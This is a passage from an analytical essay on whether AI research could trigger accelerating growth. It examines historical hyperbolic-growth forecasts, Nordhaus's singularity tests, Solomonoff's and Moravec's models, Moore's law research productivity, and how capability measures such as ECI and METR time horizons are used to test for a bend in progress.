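The extrapolation failed despite fitting nineteen centuries of data well, because all 24 estimates came from a period when more technology led to more people. They contained no information about what would happen when that stopped. A longer record from the same period would have narrowed the error on the predicted date, but it would not have made the forecast more reliable.

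### How much acceleration is in the past

The earlier acceleration could still have been real even though the 1960 forecast failed. Michael Kremer's 1993 paper *Population Growth and Technological Change* treats long-run history as a closed loop. More people have more ideas, which improve technology, and better technology allows more people to be fed. Living standards stay near subsistence, so population rises with technology. This link from technology to population is the step L = C·A, with farmland in place of computing power.

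Kremer's estimates show population growth speeding up. The world had about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1, 425 million in 1500 and 1.6 billion in 1900, so average annual growth rose from 0.04% in the first period to 0.06% in the second and 0.3% in the third. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If more people produce more ideas, larger regions should have advanced further by the time European ships reconnected them. The regions broadly fit this prediction. The Old World was the most densely populated and technologically advanced, followed by the Americas and then Australia, while the inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out. This comparison is useful because it does not depend on fitting a curve through time.

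Jones noted that a model like the repaired one is consistent with the population history Kremer studied, so one law can cover both eras. Growth can accelerate when population responds to technology, because that closes the feedback loop. If parents decide family size for other reasons, the number of researchers no longer depends on technology, and growth settles at its balanced rate.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) extends the hyperbolic approach to gross world product, the total output of the world economy, over about 12,000 years. Roodman adds random shocks, so the model gives a range of possible histories instead of a single curve. The median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. The shocks make the model more realistic but also harder to refute, because a slow decade can always be attributed to bad luck. A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*,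 an online forum discussion, objects that the model treats shocks as independent of one another, when slow periods actually cluster. If stagnation tends to continue, the roughly 40 years of slow growth before 2021 should push the expected date back by at least 20 to 40 years. The commenter also thinks population growth may have caused the historical acceleration, in which case the acceleration need not resume.

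A more basic objection is that nobody knows ancient populations precisely enough to identify the curve. The US Census Bureau's compilation of published estimates gives a range of 170 to 400 million people for AD 1 and 254 to 345 million for AD 1000. Those ranges allow anything from an average decline of 0.05% a year over that millennium to average growth of 0.07% a year. The 1960 formula gives 95 million for AD 1, far below the range, so it would fit these estimates much less closely than it fitted the 24 estimates used to derive it.

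Hyperbolic growth is hard to distinguish from a few separate accelerations when the data are this poor. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has described economic history as a sequence of exponential phases, with doubling times of roughly 250,000 years for foragers, 1,000 years for farmers and 15 years for industrial societies. If growth were hyperbolic, the growth rate should also rise within each phase. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the premodern data are too unreliable to show this. Without those data, most of the visible acceleration comes from the Industrial Revolution, which could have been a single event with its own causes.

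Even if growth is assumed to be hyperbolic, the same population history fits very different dates for the asymptote. Using an interactive version of the 1960 model, *End of the world in 2026?* reports a reasonably good fit with an asymptote around 2100 and an exponent of 1.17 instead of 0.99. The published error of 5.5 years therefore understated the uncertainty in the date.

I think the regional comparison is the strongest part of this case and the shape of the ancient curve the weakest.

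### Nordhaus's signs of an approaching singularity

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether falling computing costs could accelerate a whole economy. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, but economic growth hardly responded. Nordhaus explains that the effect on growth depends on how well information can replace other inputs such as labour, energy and materials, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 1.25 means that when information becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms use 1.25% more of it relative to labour. If the elasticity is above 1, spending shifts toward information as it gets cheaper, and growth speeds up. If it is below 1, the scarce inputs take a growing share of spending, and further improvements in computing eventually stop mattering to growth.

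In a simulation that Hanson describes in *Failed Singularity Model*, Nordhaus assumes a constant labour force, an elasticity of 1.25 and technology that makes capital 10% more productive every year. Growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation never changes, because capital gradually takes over the work of labour. This mechanism differs from the one in Jones's law.

Nordhaus tested the demand side with US data on 89 categories of consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. If consumers readily switch to goods that get cheaper, those goods should take a rising share of spending, but on the whole their share fell. The other six tests concern production, and the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises their results.

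| Measure | Expected near a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | shifts toward goods with falling prices | shifts away from them | failed |
| Productivity growth | rising | slowing | failed |
| Capital's share of income | rising toward 100% | rising by about 0.5% a year | passed, but about 100 years away |
| Price of capital goods | falling fast | falling slowly, apart from computers | failed |
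| Capital relative to output | rising | falling slowly | failed |
| Information technology's share of capital | rising until it dominates | rising | passed, but over 100 years away |
| Wage growth | rising | slowing | failed |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. One commenter counts five failures among his seven tests. Hanson counted four failures out of six in an earlier version, and the two counts agree if the consumer test is left out of the seven.

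The two passed tests are weaker evidence of a distant date than the table suggests. Dividing the remaining distance by today's pace assumes a constant pace, which an accelerationist denies. In a standard production function with the simulation's values, a capital share of 30% rises by about 0.4 percentage points in the first year, before counting any growth in the amount of capital. The slow rise that Nordhaus observed is therefore roughly what his own scenario would produce in its early years. Slowing productivity growth is stronger evidence against the scenario, which requires productivity growth to speed up.

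The tests would also detect a software intelligence explosion late. AI research employs a tiny part of the workforce, and software could improve very quickly inside a few companies before wages or the national capital stock changed. A failed test is good evidence that the whole economy was not accelerating at the time, but weak evidence about what would happen inside an automated AI laboratory.

Nordhaus hoped the tests would serve as a running scoreboard. The first draft dates from 2015, and the version published in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* (Nordhaus, 2021) appeared before large language models were widely used. Its results therefore cannot show whether the economy of 2026 is accelerating. That would require running all seven tests on data from the 2020s, including those that failed, because picking one favourable series, such as a good year for productivity, would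 defeat the purpose of a scoreboard.

### Researchers that can be copied

The obvious reply to the population case is that AI researchers do not depend on births. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that the slowdown in population growth prevented the predicted singularity because money stopped turning into more people, and so more researchers. The Industrial Revolution partly made up for this with machines. AI could restore that link by turning money directly into researchers. Raising and educating a human researcher takes more than two decades, whereas a company can start another copy of an AI system as soon as it has free chips.

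This is a good reply to the demographic objection, and it makes the equation L = C·A more plausible for AI than for a modern human population. But the weak point then becomes the supply of hardware and how companies use it. On fixed hardware, the number of copies can grow only with software efficiency, and adding hardware requires money, factories and electricity. Companies must also divide their chips between research and paying customers. They could use a smaller share for research as their systems improve, much as richer parents decided to have fewer children, although competition between developers discourages this.

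Copying also doesn't make ideas easier to find, so r must still exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating on fixed hardware. Nordhaus's question about substitution applies here too, because a million extra researchers help much less if they all have to wait for the same scarce computers to test their ideas.

Anyone tracking births per woman could have seen the doomsday equation's feedback loop break down well before the change showed in total population. For AI, the equivalent measures are the number of AI researchers a given amount of computing power can run, the share of computing power that developers assign to them, and the amount of research each one completes. If any of these stops rising or starts to fall while capability is still rising as forecast, the feedback loop may already have changed. A forecast fitted to earlier capability data would then be as unreliable as the population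 forecast was in 1980.

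## Computers that help design computers

Computing is the closest precedent for AI that does AI research, because engineers design each generation of chips with software that runs on earlier chips. Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec wrote equations for this loop long before the current growth models, and researchers can now test their assumptions against half a century of chip data.

### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

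Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from two observations: the cost of computing was halving about every four years, and at most several thousand scientists and engineers were responsible for the progress. Machines with human-level ability then join them. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys and c the size of the research community, people and machines together. Both equal 1 at the start. Then

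dc/dt = s·x

growth rate of x = 0.173·c

The yearly spending s buys machines, which enlarge the community. The larger community cuts the cost of computing faster, so the same spending then buys more machines. The constant 0.173 is the growth rate that doubles x in four years when c is 1. Once the machines match the human community, c is 2 and the doubling time falls to two years.

Any positive spending produces an asymptote. If a year's spending could buy machines equal to the whole human community at starting prices, the asymptote comes after about 4.5 years. With a tenth of that spending it comes after 11 years, and with a hundredth after about 21.5, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. Ord simplifies the idea to a series of doublings in which machines do all the research. The first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long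 as the one before, so all the doublings together take four years.

Solomonoff's dates depended on when the machines would arrive. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would cost $100 billion then and $100 million forty years later. Spending $10 million a year from 2025 would put the asymptote around 2036. He expected the equations to break down before they reached infinity, and the research community to have grown at least a hundredfold by then. He predicted acceleration only once machines rival the human researchers, so steady progress in chips since 1985 doesn't contradict the forecast.

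*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) describes a more gradual transition. In the model, a constant number of people add to the world's knowledge at a steady pace, computers add to it in proportion to their speed, and each addition to knowledge multiplies that speed by a fixed factor. While computers contribute little, their speed grows roughly exponentially. The table shows the model's path when human effort alone would double computer speed every two years.

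| Computers' share of the research | Growth rate relative to people alone | Years left before the asymptote |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 13.3 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.3 |

In the model, when computers do a tenth of the work, growth is only 11% faster than before, with less than seven years to go. The model lets computers substitute freely for people. If some tasks still had to wait for a person, the speed-up would be smaller.

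Moravec doubted the assumption that every piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He tried weaker links between knowledge and speed, but the asymptote was hard to remove. If speed rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential, but if it rises as the square of knowledge, the asymptote returns. This is the same threshold as in Jones's law. If speed is knowledge raised to the power p, and research adds knowledge in proportion to effort, then λ = 1, β = 1/p and r = p. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec gave a cleaner version based on the power law for hyperbolic growth and found the double-exponential case, which has no asymptote.

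### Moore's law as a test

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) notes that, if Solomonoff's argument holds, Moore's law implies its own breakdown through an enormous acceleration. Part of this feedback loop was already running by 2009, when *transcending moores law* described engineers using computers to make better design software and better control systems for chip factories. Yet the transistor count grew at a roughly steady 35% a year from 1971 to 2014.

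Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to the working-paper version (2017), they divided the total research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers by the wage of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. They assumed that transistor counts grew at a constant rate, so if Moore's law has slowed, each researcher's contribution has fallen by even more than they estimated.

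These figures refute Solomonoff's second equation, in which the growth rate is proportional to the size of the research community. Under that equation, an 18-fold increase in researchers would have cut the doubling time for chips to six weeks by 2014. Conversely, with λ at 1, a research staff the size of 1971's working on the technology of 2014 would have produced growth of about 2% a year, or a doubling every 36 years.

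The same data give the β of 0.2 for semiconductors. Research productivity, the growth rate achieved per researcher, fell by about 7% a year while transistor counts grew by 35%, and 7/35 is 0.2. For the whole US economy, the same calculation divides 5% by about 1.5%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites the published estimates of β for the economy, which are 3.1 if λ is 1 and 2.4 if λ is 3/4. Both give almost the same r.

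Deciding whose spending counts as chip research is hard. Intel spent only 0.4% of the industry's total in 1971, so its budget grew much faster than the industry's. The last column below shows 35% divided by the growth rate of research effort, under four of the definitions that Bloom and colleagues tried.

| Research counted, 1971–2014 | Rise in research effort | r |
|---|---|---|
| Only the share that patents link to semiconductors | 8-fold | 7.3 |
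| Baseline | 18-fold | 5.1 |
| All research by chip firms, with conglomerates given less weight | 26-fold | 4.6 |
| Intel alone, semiconductor share | 347-fold | 2.6 |

r is well above 1 under every definition. *GATE* uses a similar value, 5.2 (range 4.3 to 7.1), based on data on graphics processors from 2006 to 2022.

### Why high returns did not produce acceleration

With r near 5, a closed loop should have accelerated strongly, but the link from technology to labour was missing. Between 1971 and 2014, the transistor count rose about three-million-fold and research effort rose 18-fold. If the number of researchers had risen in proportion to the chips' power, as in L = C·A, research effort would also have risen about three-million-fold. Design software took over a lot of calculation, but people still did most of the work that limited the pace, and companies had to keep paying for more researchers.

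Moore's law is therefore weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, but good evidence against the broader claim that a technology's progress accelerates whenever people use the technology to improve itself. The measured β already includes the help that better computers gave each researcher, and is still above zero. Using a technology to improve itself accelerates progress only if each gain adds more research capacity than the next gain requires. For that to happen at the measured β of 0.2 and with λ at 1, a 32-fold increase in transistors would have had to at least double the research staff.

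The next table shows Ord's version of Solomonoff's series with measured parameters, assuming that machines do all the research and their number rises in proportion to the technology level.

| Source of the parameters | λ | β | Successive doublings (years) | Asymptote after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's assumption | 1 | 0 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| Bloom and colleagues, semiconductors | 1 | 0.2 | 2, 1.15, 0.66, 0.38 | 4.7 years |
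| *GATE*, hardware | 0.4 | 0.077 | 2, 1.6, 1.3, 1.0 | 10 years |
| Bloom and colleagues, US economy | 1 | 3.1 | 2, 8.6, 37, 158 | never |

Solomonoff was wrong to assume that ideas never get harder to find, but correcting this for chips moves the asymptote by less than a year. The obstacles the equation leaves out matter more. Ord points out that sustaining Moore's law also took growing amounts of capital, and that a new generation of chips takes time to manufacture however quickly it is designed.

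The steadiness of Moore's law is also partly deliberate. Bloom and colleagues note that research programmes often treated the next doubling as a target. Companies may therefore have spent whatever was needed to meet it. The estimate of r still holds, because it uses the growth of both effort and output. But the straight line on the chart is little evidence of how fast chips would have improved on a different budget.

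Chips are also close to the most favourable precedent, since only one estimate of β, for cotton, is lower than the one for semiconductors. β is between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields and about 1.1 for the sales of individual companies. A forecaster who uses the semiconductor value for AI software therefore assumes that AI research resembles one of the easiest fields to keep improving.

### Kurzweil's double exponential

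Over a longer period, and measured by cost, computing did seem to accelerate. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. This figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil concluded that the rate of exponential growth was itself growing exponentially. He attributed this to people using better technology to create the next generation and putting more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. The added resources can speed up progress without any self-improvement.

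Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested this kind of claim statistically in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They used six series on data storage, bandwidth, calculating speed and the cost of each, five of which reached back to the nineteenth century. They kept only the record-setting machines from each series. They then fitted a family of curves that includes the exponential as a special case, and allowed for errors that persist from one year to the next, because a run of lucky years can otherwise look like acceleration.

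For all six series, Nagy and colleagues rejected the exponential in favour of a hyperbola, and also in favour of two exponentials joined at a break, with faster growth after the break. On a score that penalises extra parameters, the broken exponential beat the hyperbola for five of the six series, and the hyperbola beat Kurzweil's double exponential for four. The differences were too small for the researchers to choose a best model, and the estimated dates of the asymptotes were too uncertain to use.

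The long-run acceleration was real, but it may have been a single event. Nordhaus, using separate data, placed a major break around the Second World War. Much of the speed-up that Kurzweil described also happened before computers could do much to design their successors, and the early machines in these series include mechanical calculators and punch-card machines. The fits contain no data on research effort, so they cannot distinguish the effect of a feedback loop from that of a rising budget.

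Later data did not fit the continued acceleration. Kurzweil's three doubling times imply a growth rate that rises by about 1.5% a year, so computing per dollar would be doubling roughly every eight months by 2025. *GATE* starts from growth in hardware efficiency of 27.5% a year, a doubling time of about two and a half years. The two measures of computing differ, but hardly enough to explain a nearly fourfold gap. A hyperbola fitted to the older cost data has the same problem, since its doubling times must also keep shrinking. The broken exponential would need another break, this time toward slower growth. Nagy and colleagues had warned that once a modeller allows two trends, nothing rules out a third.

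In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared two rules for forecasting costs: one in which costs fall at a steady rate over time, and the experience curve, which ties costs to cumulative production. The two rules performed almost equally well because production had grown exponentially. With data like this, researchers cannot tell whether progress came from the passage of time or from the accumulated work. They would need data from a period in which production sharply changed pace.

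### EURISKO

Software can complete the feedback loop without waiting for a factory, and programmers tried this early. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that rediscovered elementary mathematics by following heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding promising ideas. AM gradually stopped finding promising ideas because its heuristics were fixed and suited its later concepts poorly. Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also modify its heuristics.

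Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried and failed to make their General Problem Solver improve its own methods. Lenat's later program, EURISKO, succeeded in several problem areas, but Solomonoff reported in 1985 that Lenat had not been able to make it devise good heuristics for itself. EURISKO stopped improving because getting better at a task did not make it better at finding further improvements. In Burtsev's terms, its reproduction number was below 1, even though it could rewrite its own rules.

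One program from the early 1980s is not enough to determine what today's systems can do, and Lenat remained optimistic. Researchers could have used EURISKO to measure the feedback loop if they had a log of how many useful heuristics each round produced and how many of those helped find others.

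## Capability scores and tests for a bend in the curve

Unlike EURISKO, today's AI systems have a long record of test scores, which researchers have searched for signs of acceleration. Test results rank models, but a ranking alone doesn't give a growth rate. To calculate one, researchers first have to put capability on a numerical scale, and the scale they choose can affect whether they find acceleration.

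Ord explains that a chess player's Elo rating, for example, is the logarithm of the player's strength, and that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Suppose there are no draws and a chess program gains 100 points a year against an opponent who never improves.

| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Wins per 100 games |
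|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.8 | 64 |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 | 76 |
| 3 | 300 | 5.6 | 85 |
| 4 | 400 | 10 | 91 |

In computer chess, the rating rises linearly, the odds of winning grow exponentially, by 78% a year, and the win rate gains less each year. Papers that report linear progress in computer chess could therefore equally well report exponential progress. Ord finds the same ambiguity in general measures of AI.

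Asymptotes are less sensitive to the scale. If a quantity grows without limit before some date, its logarithm does too, so the asymptote stays at the same date. But taking logarithms can turn super-exponential growth into something slower. This complicates tests of growth models, because a rising growth rate is what a few years of data might reveal.

Even an asymptote can come from the choice of scale alone. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure. Suppose a system completes 90% of its tasks and its success rate rises by one percentage point a month. It averages 10 tasks per failure at the start, 20 after five months, 40 after seven and a half, and 80 after eight and three quarters. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and after ten months the success rate reaches 100% and the average is infinite. The curve is an exact hyperbola, even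 though the success rate rose at a constant pace. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. Early descriptions of black holes had a singularity at the event horizon, which physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates.

Ord describes METR's time horizon as "somewhat like" a mean time between failures. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks of any length, provided they were the kinds of task in METR's collection. It might still be unable to learn on the job or have original ideas.

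### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is a poor instrument for long trends. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out, a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, a good model and a superb one both score 100%, and models improve so fast that they spend little time in between. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method is item response theory, which comes from educational testing and estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In a common version,

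probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the question and a how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Models that attempt both an easy and a hard benchmark link the two, so the scale can extend beyond the range of either.

Rearranging the formula gives odds of success of e^(a(θ − b)). Ability on this scale works like an Elo rating with tasks as the opponents. If ability rises by the same number of points each year, the odds of success on any given task grow by the same factor each year. The points have no natural unit, since doubling every θ and b while halving every a leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe this as the trade-off for combining so many benchmarks, because nothing outside the index defines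 what a point means.

Whether a model appears ahead of trend also depends on the mix of benchmarks. Anthropic keeps an internal version of ECI, called AECI. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of ECI. If so, a model that improves mainly at coding could be ahead of trend on AECI but on trend on ECI.

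### Time horizons

METR's time horizon gets its unit from people. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. AI agents then attempt the same task, usually six times each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a logistic curve to each agent's results:

log odds of success = c − d × log₂(task length)

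The 50% horizon is the task length at which the log odds of success are zero. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures that tdo (2025) collected in *tdko's Shortform* on an online forum. These imply a d of about 0.57, so doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by 43%. An AI with the same d and twice the horizon has 1.76 times the odds of success on any given task. Under this formula, exponential growth in the horizon is equivalent to linear growth in an Elo-like score.

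The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises nearly in a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI developers than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed the easy stretch after GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes. A developer improving at a constant pace would have seen the horizon grow faster during that stretch and then return to its normal rate.

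The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurements and used an expert's value instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The growth rate is more robust because an error that multiplies every task length by the same factor cancels out. An error that grows with task length would not, so the trend could be wrong if, for example, METR recruited better people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

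The collection also has too few long tasks. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its 2025–26 tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at a doubling every four months, so a bend of almost any plausible size could go undetected.

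In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the horizon at the end of 2026 had been 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The horizon kept growing exponentially, and faster than the long-run average Cotra had started from.

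Measuring capability became harder as the tasks became less clear-cut. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are closer to deciding what to research than most coding tasks are, so the headline time horizon probably overstates how much of the research loop AI can automate.

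### Effective compute

Effective compute is the closest of these measures to the A of the growth models, because its software component is an efficiency and has a natural unit. Epoch AI estimates it by combining the trend in capability with records of each model's training compute. Suppose ten times the training compute, with the same software, raises the score by 10 points. If a later model scores 10 points more than an earlier one trained with the same compute, software has become ten times as efficient.

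In this calculation, ECI is proportional to the logarithm of effective compute, so a straight line in ECI means that effective compute is growing exponentially, and an upward bend means that its growth rate is rising. That holds only if each point requires the same proportional increase in compute at every level. If points at the top of the scale require smaller increases, ECI will bend upward even when effective compute grows at a constant rate. The calculation also counts only training compute, although recent models improve considerably when they use more compute on each answer. Ord adds that even unlimited effective compute may not lead to success in fields where nobody can score the answers cleanly.

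None of these measures is in units of research labour, which the threshold of r = 1 requires. Nobody has established how many extra researchers a ten-point rise in ECI or a doubled time horizon is equivalent to.

### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public over another yardstick, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Its logarithm is the pretraining loss:

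loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the word fragment that came next)

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published losses for the company's models and argued for perplexity "as a metric to compare between model developers" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures the loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. Perplexity, the number of equally likely continuations that would leave a model equally uncertain, fell from 2.7 to 2.1 over that range.

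Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits to the loss and not to cross each limit until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed shared limits. The loss is attractive for tracking growth because OpenAI has used the same kind of test since GPT-3.5, the test needs no human timings, and there is no set of tasks that models could eventually all solve. But no text is perfectly predictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, and a curve that flattens near that floor could hide continuing progress.

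Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures behind the objection.

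| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four and scores 12 points below o3. Three of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. Kaplan also objects that developers can shift the measured loss by changing how they train the model or format the test, and that a limit on loss would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

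Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress a loss curve misses. Among open-weight reasoning models, ECI at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the ECI of the best models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this figure applies to the leading companies. If it does, a feedback loop could run for a long time through improvements in reinforcement learning while the loss curve stayed straight.

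### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures of capability for a bend. Two were ECI, which goes back to March 2022, and the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon. The other two were indices that Epoch AI built from question-by-question results using item response models. One covers several mathematics benchmarks, and the other covers WeirdML V2, in which AI models write machine-learning code under tight restrictions. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of the four measures.

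| Curve | Score y at time t | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and other models | one jump, one change of slope |
| Piecewise linear | one line, or two that meet at a break | at most one change of slope |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises steadily |
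| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at t₀ |

A curve with more parameters almost always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It used expanding-window cross-validation, fitting each curve to the early part of a record, measuring the forecast's error on later scores, then adding one observation and repeating the procedure to the end of the record. The main criterion, which Epoch AI fixed in advance, was the typical error over the six months after each window. The first window ended in January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML.

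Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways and reached the same broad conclusions each time. One version used only models that set a new record, and another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. To test how secure the rankings were, Epoch AI repeated the comparison with single observations or short stretches of data removed. It counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials among the best.

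ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Across the three, the best fit used separate trends for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and for other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. A single straight line fitted WeirdML V2 best.

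The researchers already knew that the distinction between reasoning and other models would matter, which gave the best-performing curve an advantage that no forecaster would have had in early 2024. Several curves with rising slopes did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The WeirdML result is also tentative because the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

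The comparison neither shows a feedback loop nor rules one out. Two straight lines represent a single step in the growth rate, which a new training method could produce even if AI did none of the research. A loop strong enough to matter should make the slope keep rising after the step, but a steady rise would be hard to see. On ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and Epoch AI puts Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, at 154. If the slope had steadily doubled over those 17 months, a well-chosen straight line would have stayed within one point of the true curve, while the confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro alone is seven points wide. Forecasting is a better test than fitting, because the same line extended by another six months would be about five points too low. However, only a handful of record-setting models appear in any six months.

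The eight curves also leave out the one that Jones's law predicts. If the score is proportional to the logarithm of A, hyperbolic growth in A gives

y = a − c·ln(t₀ − t)

Epoch AI fits its hyperbola to the score, which implies that A grows as e^(b/(t₀ − t)), far more explosively than any hyperbola in A. The quadratic could approximate the missing logarithmic curve over a short period. Still, whether the hyperbola fits better or worse than the other curves would be weak evidence about a closed loop under Jones's law. Adding the logarithmic curve to the comparison would be easy and would improve the test.

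Finally, the comparison makes no correction for the chips and researchers that companies were adding throughout.

### What caused the 2024 speed-up

The date of the bend is better evidence of its cause than its shape is. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. These figures are lower than the two- to threefold difference between reasoning and other models because they compare the whole frontier before and after a date.

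If AI tools caused the 90% increase by multiplying research labour, then under Jones's law they would have had to raise effective labour 1.9-fold if λ is 1, and 3.6-fold if λ is 0.5. The models released in spring 2024 were developed months earlier, when the best available assistant was GPT-4, which had a four-minute horizon. GPT-4 could save a programmer some typing, but it could hardly have doubled a research laboratory's output. Todd estimates that even in early 2026, with far better tools, a plausible 1.6-fold rise in researchers' productivity would have sped up overall progress only about 1.2-fold.

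The remaining explanation is that people changed how models were trained and used. Epoch AI lists several such changes from the same few months: more reinforcement learning, more compute spent on each answer, and models that write out their reasoning. The pattern across benchmarks fits this explanation. Progress sped up in mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning is easy to apply because a computer can check the answers. WeirdML V2 allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers had not concentrated on, but a general increase in research productivity should have sped up progress there too.

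OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the break in ECI, so the dates do not match exactly. The gap may arise because fitting two connected lines to data that contain a jump can place the break too early. The easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes may also have exaggerated the bend in the time horizon, but it cannot explain the bend in ECI, which does not use human completion times.

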